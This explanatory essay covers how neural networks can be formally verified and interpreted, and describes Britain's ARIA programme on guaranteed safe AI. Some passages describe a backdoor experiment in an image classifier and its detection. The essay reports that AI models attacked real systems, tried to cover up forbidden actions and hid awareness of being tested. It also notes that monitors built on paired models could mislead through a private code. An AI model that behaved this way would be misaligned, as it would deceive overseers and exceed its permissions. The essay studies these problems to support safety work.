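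Verification matters even though people can plot each fᵢ. In one of Bassan and colleagues' examples, sampled points suggested that fixing one feature guaranteed a yes, but between those points another feature's contribution fell far enough to reverse the decision.

Each verifier call can still take a lot of computation. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that finding sufficient reasons is in P when every feature has a small fixed set of possible values, but coNP-hard for neural additive models with continuous inputs. A component with only one input can still be complex if it is a large network. The 2026 method works because its components are small.

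An additive model can't replace a language model because its features can't interact, so it can't compute XOR from two inputs. Any additive score satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0). XOR requires both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be at least zero, so the two sums can't be equal.

### Multiplication instead of ReLU

Bilinear layers do allow inputs to interact. They come from the gated layers common in current language models, which multiply two sets of values together after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out that function:

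y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Adding a constant 1 to the input list provides the biases.

Each output is then a sum of terms Bⱼₖ·xⱼ·xₖ, and we can calculate the table B from the weights. For example, one network might compute x₁·x₂ with one hidden unit, and another might compute ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² with two. Their weights look different, but once we make B symmetric by averaging Bⱼₖ and Bₖⱼ, both networks have the same table, with ½ in the two off-diagonal places and 0 elsewhere. They therefore agree on every input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that a ReLU layer has no such table, because the input determines which of its terms are active.

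Like any symmetric table, this one can also be split into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a weight (an eigenvalue). The output is the weighted sum of the input's squared projections onto those directions. In the example, the directions are those of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with weights ½ and −½. If no weight is negative, the output is nonnegative for all real inputs, and this can be proved without a verifier. Here one weight is negative, so the output is negative for some inputs.

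In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stack such layers into networks called χ-nets. Three layers give a polynomial of degree up to eight. For an image of 1,024 pixels, the full table of the polynomial's coefficients would have about 10²⁴ entries per output, but the network stores it as a tree of small tables. In a string diagram, a copy box feeds each layer the same values twice, and everything else is linear.

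Their algorithm changes the coordinates between layers without changing the function, ranks the directions at each point by how much they contribute to the whole network, and removes the least important. On photographs of house numbers, they could remove about 70 per cent of a three-layer network's dimensions without losing accuracy. The remaining directions included edge detectors and rough digit shapes. Analysing each layer in isolation missed most of this structure. By their measure, the layers appeared to use 83 to 229 dimensions when analysed separately, but only 2 to 13 as part of the whole network.

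χ-nets with one to four layers were between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. The best χ-net reached 86.5 per cent.

Dooms and colleagues also bound the error from removing dimensions. The difference between the original and reduced networks' tables is at most ε times the size of the original table. They leave a bound on the loss for future work, and it may be weak for deep networks. For a degree-eight polynomial, the output error can be as large as the table error multiplied by the eighth power of the input's length, which is a factor of 100 million for an input of length 10.

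### Bilinear transformers

The developers say on the project's website, CompInterp (2025), that they are extending these methods to transformers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) has since applied tensor methods to a transformer with two attention layers, trained on a large collection of text. This transformer uses a product of two linear attention patterns in place of the usual attention weights, so the whole model is a polynomial.

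Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two models' tables. A recursive method computes it layer by layer without writing out the tables. The similarity is 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. For these models, a calculation on the weights can therefore prove this relationship without running either model.

Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the measure verifies that two networks have the same internal logic, but it ignores differences in mechanism by design, so it gives a similarity of 1 to the one-unit and two-unit networks for x₁·x₂.

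A similarity slightly below 1 guarantees much less. The measure averages over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, which may look nothing like real images or text. For example, the functions x and x + 0.1x² have a similarity of about 0.985, but at x = 10 the second is twice the first.

In the most interesting experiment, the experimenters gave an image classifier a backdoor. They trained it on house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond added to 10 per cent of the images and those images labelled "9". The classifier then answered "9" for 96 per cent of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. The experimenters grouped versions of the network into those from before the attack and those from after it. They scored each similarity measure by taking the average similarity within each group and subtracting the average similarity between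 the groups. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09. Tensor similarity scored 0.24, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger.

This method needs a version of the model from before the attack. It shows that the function has changed and which output is affected, but it doesn't identify the diamond. In the language model, it separated stages of training that other measures didn't clearly separate. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for detecting changes than for identifying the components responsible.

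Adding layers also makes some problems hard again. A single bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree two, and we can use its eigenvalues to check whether it is ever negative. Two layers can give degree four, and deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard. The tables make equality easy to check in deep models, but many safety properties are inequalities like this one.

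### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep the usual nonlinear functions and remove most of the connections instead. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. This pushes the model towards a readable network with more neurons and fewer connections for each, unlike Elhage and colleagues' polysemantic network.

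They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

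In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. For example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The full model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error on inputs outside the original task is good evidence that the explanation describes the mechanism.

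It still isn't a proof. Gao and colleagues note that freezing the rest of the model at its averages is an imperfect test, and their search sometimes left in unnecessary parts that they removed by hand. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to understand. The bracket circuit was also less isolated than the quotation circuit, with 283 connections to the rest of the network before counting some components they left out of the description.

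Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

### Replacements and stand-ins

One objection is that people don't use these networks. We learn nothing directly about Claude or GPT-6 by explaining a χ-net that reads house numbers.

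One reply is that networks designed to be easier to explain could replace ordinary ones. Weight-sparse transformers are too expensive for this to be realistic. Bilinear models are more realistic replacements. Dooms and colleagues report that Pearce and colleagues found transformers with bilinear layers to be only 6 per cent less sample-efficient, which slightly longer training can offset if there is enough data. But *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers sometimes trail the best gated layers in performance and data efficiency, and proposes a modified layer to close the gap. Developers would also have to train a bilinear model from scratch, and they have little reason to do so until somebody shows that the analysis still works on a large model. The largest test of tensor similarity used a model with two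 layers.

The other reply is that a readable network can stand in for an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model, using learned maps called bridges to translate between the sparse and ordinary models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception.

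A bridged model is a replacement network, so a proof about it would apply to the ordinary model only if the difference between the two were bounded. Gao and colleagues measured that difference only on samples.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also make a more modest case for their models, as test beds where researchers can check interpretability methods against exact answers. I think this is the most convincing use for now. A method that fails on a network whose function we can read from its weights is unlikely to be reliable on one where we can't. Researchers can also get ideas from readable networks about what to look for, as with the long-list failure, and then test those ideas on the model people actually use.

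## From verified parts to claims about a deployed model

If researchers overcame every obstacle described so far, and each part of a large language model had an explanation whose error was proven to be small, the model's developer could prove a good deal about the function it computes. To claim that the deployed model is safe, the developer would still need a formal definition of "safe", a set of inputs that covers how people use the model, an explanation that omits no relevant feature, and a description of the tools and people around the model.

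### Writing down the property

The property was easy to state for the transformers that found the largest of four numbers because "largest" has an exact definition, which honesty lacks. A rule that the model never outputs a false sentence would forbid fiction and honest mistakes, but allow misleading truths. For example, a car dealer's chatbot that has a car's accident report could follow this rule and still mislead a customer who asks whether the car has been in an accident, by answering that it passed its inspection in March.

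A complete explanation of the model would give us better terms for defining honesty, because the definition could refer to the model's internal values, but we would still have to choose the definition. If a feature B(s) measures the probability the model assigns to a sentence s being true, we could require B(s) > ½ for every sentence the model asserts. Honest mistakes would no longer count as lies, but the chatbot would still pass, because it takes the sentence about the inspection to be true. To catch it, the definition would have to mention what the customer will infer, which is a fact about the customer. Somebody would also have to decide when a sentence is an assertion rather than a line in a story, and what would show that B measures belief.

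### Inputs that cover use

Ladner and Althoff describe a safety auditor who reads the features of a replacement network to decide which requests to refuse. For one request, the most active features concern cultivating a pathogen, so the auditor blocks it. When the request is slightly reworded, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

They measured how often this happens by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change to the text, scoring identical lists 1 and lists with no overlap 0. For GPT-2's autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym gave a score of 0.27 in the worst layer. When another language model rephrased the sentence, the score was 0.05, or about two shared features. Gemma 2's autoencoders were more stable, scoring 0.62 and 0.33 respectively. Some of the change in features may reflect real changes in GPT-2,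 since its next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements.

A guarantee therefore has to cover rewordings, and there are too many to list. A sentence of 30 words with three synonyms for each has 4³⁰ versions, about 10¹⁸. Ladner and Althoff propose enclosing the numerical representations of each word and its synonyms in a continuous region, so that one proof covers every combination. But the region wouldn't necessarily include the same request in Portuguese, or in a document that an agent downloads while working on something else. Calculations on the weights can't settle whether the region covers enough, because that requires a prediction about users.

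Software could reject any input outside the verified region. For a drone, this might mean not flying above a certain altitude. But a chatbot verified only on regions around a few thousand sentences would have to reject almost every input.

### Features that nobody listed

An explanation can also leave out something that matters. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and omitting it raises the model's loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too small to notice. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that an autoencoder might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the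 computing power.

A worst-case bound is more useful here because it also limits the effect of everything an explanation omits. However, the certified errors of today's replacement networks are much too large to rule out harm.

Researchers could instead interpret the model's own neurons, which form a complete list by construction. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in modern models are understandable, although polysemantic neurons had seemed to make this approach hopeless. The argument is based partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.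 Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

If these estimates hold up, the outlook is much better than it seemed from the toy experiments with absolute values. They still would not prove that a harmful mechanism is absent, since 2 per cent of a million neurons is 20,000, and such a mechanism might use some of them. Labels can also be incomplete. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how these weak responses are counted. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

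### Tools and people

A model's output can do harm only when something acts on it, such as a program that carries out a command or a person who follows advice. Suppose we prove that an agent never deletes a file outside a folder called "temporary". If someone has put a link in that folder to a customer database, the agent may delete the database without violating the property. To rule this out, we need a description of the file system as well as the neural network. If a person has to approve each deletion, we also need to know how carefully that person reads requests after reviewing many in a day.

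In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the British Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took unintended actions. Narayan said operators had given each agent a task, usually with rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days. The agents then acted in ways the operators hadn't anticipated. An operator who can't anticipate an action may also leave it out of a formal description of the agent's environment.

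### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to include an AI system's surroundings from the start. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. They argue that the main alternatives are inadequate for highly autonomous systems and for safety-critical uses. Relying on tests is a problem because an autonomous system can get into situations nobody tested, partly through its own actions.

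Consider a 100-litre tank with a pump that adds or removes water once a minute. A small neural network reads the level x and chooses the change u(x), so the next level is x + u(x). This equation is the world model, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. It is enough to prove that

u(x) ≤ 90 − x for every x from 0 to 90.

If a tank starts with at most 90 litres, it will then hold at most 90 litres after every minute, however long the pump runs. Somebody has to find the number 90 first, but a verifier only has to check one inequality about a small network.

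The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network. A more capable AI system could also design the controller, and we would verify the controller without knowing how that system works. Guaranteed safe AI therefore avoids much of the problem of interpretation, as long as people can describe the task and its surroundings precisely enough.

Some interpretability researchers want similarly exact claims about the inside of a language model. They think the field should give up on proving that a model never produces harmful output and instead look for claims that hold without exception on a limited, precisely defined set of inputs. One such claim might be that a circuit never activates a certain feature on those inputs. Software engineers do something similar when they prove that one routine in a word processor never reads the wrong part of memory, even though they can't prove that the whole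 program will never crash.

Rival explanations don't matter here as long as one of them is enough to prove the claim, and a search for counterexamples may reveal a route that the researchers overlooked. Somani's verified quotation circuit, with its fixed list of 1,280 prompts, is an early example. But the claim's usefulness depends on its set of inputs. A proof about all ten-word prompts, for example, does not cover an agent that has just read a thousand-page manual.

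### ARIA's programme and its change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is putting £59 million into a programme on such guarantees. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. It originally had three strands: mathematical tools, specialised AI systems that could use them, and demonstrations in areas such as energy and supply chains.

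In late 2025, ARIA dropped the second strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than expected, so general models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems, let the existing ones finish, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

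The reasons were partly political. The original plan aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also says that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Neither reason is evidence against the mathematics or evidence that it works at scale.

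Cybersecurity is a promising place to start because the rules of a program are exact. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing such proofs by hand becomes too much work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes AI can change this.

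Category theory is meant to provide a common language for the world models. Separate languages exist for electronic circuits, random processes and continuous motion, but a real system may combine all three. Ammann says the programme is betting on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" because many of these notations are diagrams in the categorical sense and so could be combined by exact rules. Suppose our tank releases at most 5 litres a minute while its level is at most 90, and a second tank is safe while at most 5 litres a minute flow in. The two guarantees then combine into one for both tanks.

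In such a diagram, a neural network can be a single box. Ammann sees networks as more of a practical challenge than one of meaning, since the language can already express continuous functions, and a network is one. The aim is to store the network in a form that algorithms can use efficiently. Category theory here organises claims about the system around the network, while the certificates for the network itself come from other methods, such as the inequality for the pump.

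ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on categorical probability and on double categories, which have two kinds of arrow, as well as projects that don't centre on category theory. Some other categorical projects have closed. The intended result is a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL. The thesis presents this as a hope and doesn't report that the common language has made any system easier to verify yet.

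### Criticisms and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs are about mathematical symbols, not the physical world. It argues that the most serious threats from AI involve things too complex to model in full, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. Our tank has a simple version of this problem. If a storm adds 20 litres in one minute, the level can reach 110 and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake.

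Defenders can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes everything the real system could do. ARIA wants models like this, even if they also include things the system couldn't do. If rain adds at most 5 litres a minute, we can require u(x) ≤ 85 − x, which keeps the tank at or below 90 without a forecast of how likely rain is. Ammann also proposes monitoring systems while they run. If the level rises faster than the model allows, the monitor can switch control to a backup.

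This reply works well for a tank, because people can estimate how much rain is possible and a sensor can measure the level, but less well for a chatbot that gives advice. A model that included every way a person might react to the advice would include reactions that lead to harm, so the verifier could prove little. A narrower model would need evidence about people that nobody has in the required form.

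Whoever receives a proof also has to know that it describes the system actually running. Ammann lists this as an open problem and notes that existing work on cryptographic proofs and secure supply chains would need further development.

### What developers rely on now

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial ones are needed more urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Anthropic also wants to know why models have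 attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a language model's internal values into text. The tool uses two copies of a language model, trained together. The first describes a list of internal values, and the second tries to reconstruct the values from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the findings.

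The reconstruction resembles the test for compositional faithfulness, which also turns human terms back into mathematics, and it has the same weakness as the "banana" labels. Training could produce a private code between the two copies that reconstructs the values well but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, although they became more informative as training went on. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors on tools of this kind, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

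Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested. In that study, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations, worked better than more complex methods.

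Two teams with full access to leading models have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. This is good evidence that a complete explanation is unlikely in the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence that one is impossible in principle, since a team that wants results within 18 months would make the same choice if a complete explanation were possible but took ten years.

### What AI provers can and can't change

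AI systems may shorten those ten years. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Systems that can do this might also prove theorems about neural networks.

They would save labour, since people did most of the work on the compact proofs by hand. They might also notice structure that people had missed, which can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. A program such as Lean could check the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* already lists work on how language models make formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

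AI can also simplify a proof after finding it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original was about 229 times as long as the shortened version, and it may be possible to shorten first proofs about neural networks just as much.

Every provable statement has a shortest proof under given rules, and a better prover can't shorten it. For some networks, that proof is probably enormous. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no proof system with efficient checking has polynomial-length proofs of this property for every ReLU network that outputs 1 on all inputs. A particular trained network may still have a short proof. If it doesn't, an AI system could train a replacement that is easier to verify, but the guarantee would cover only the replacement.

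Also, some statements we would like to prove are false. If a certain prompt makes a model give instructions for a dangerous weapon, no prover can show that the model never does so. A good prover might find the prompt, which would at least help the developer fix the model.

Being able to write proofs also doesn't settle which property to prove. If we ask an AI system for any pump controller that provably never lets the tank overflow, it can give us one that always empties the tank. That controller is useless, even though its proof is short and correct. We would notice this quickly and add a minimum level, but a mistake in the definition of honesty may be as subtle as the chatbot's answer about the inspection. An AI system could point out that example, but people would have to decide whether the answer is acceptable. If the system wrote both the definition and the proof, the proof checker wouldn't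 detect a bad definition.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA therefore also funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected should decide questions such as how much risk is acceptable. Ammann adds that how much AI can help with this still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.
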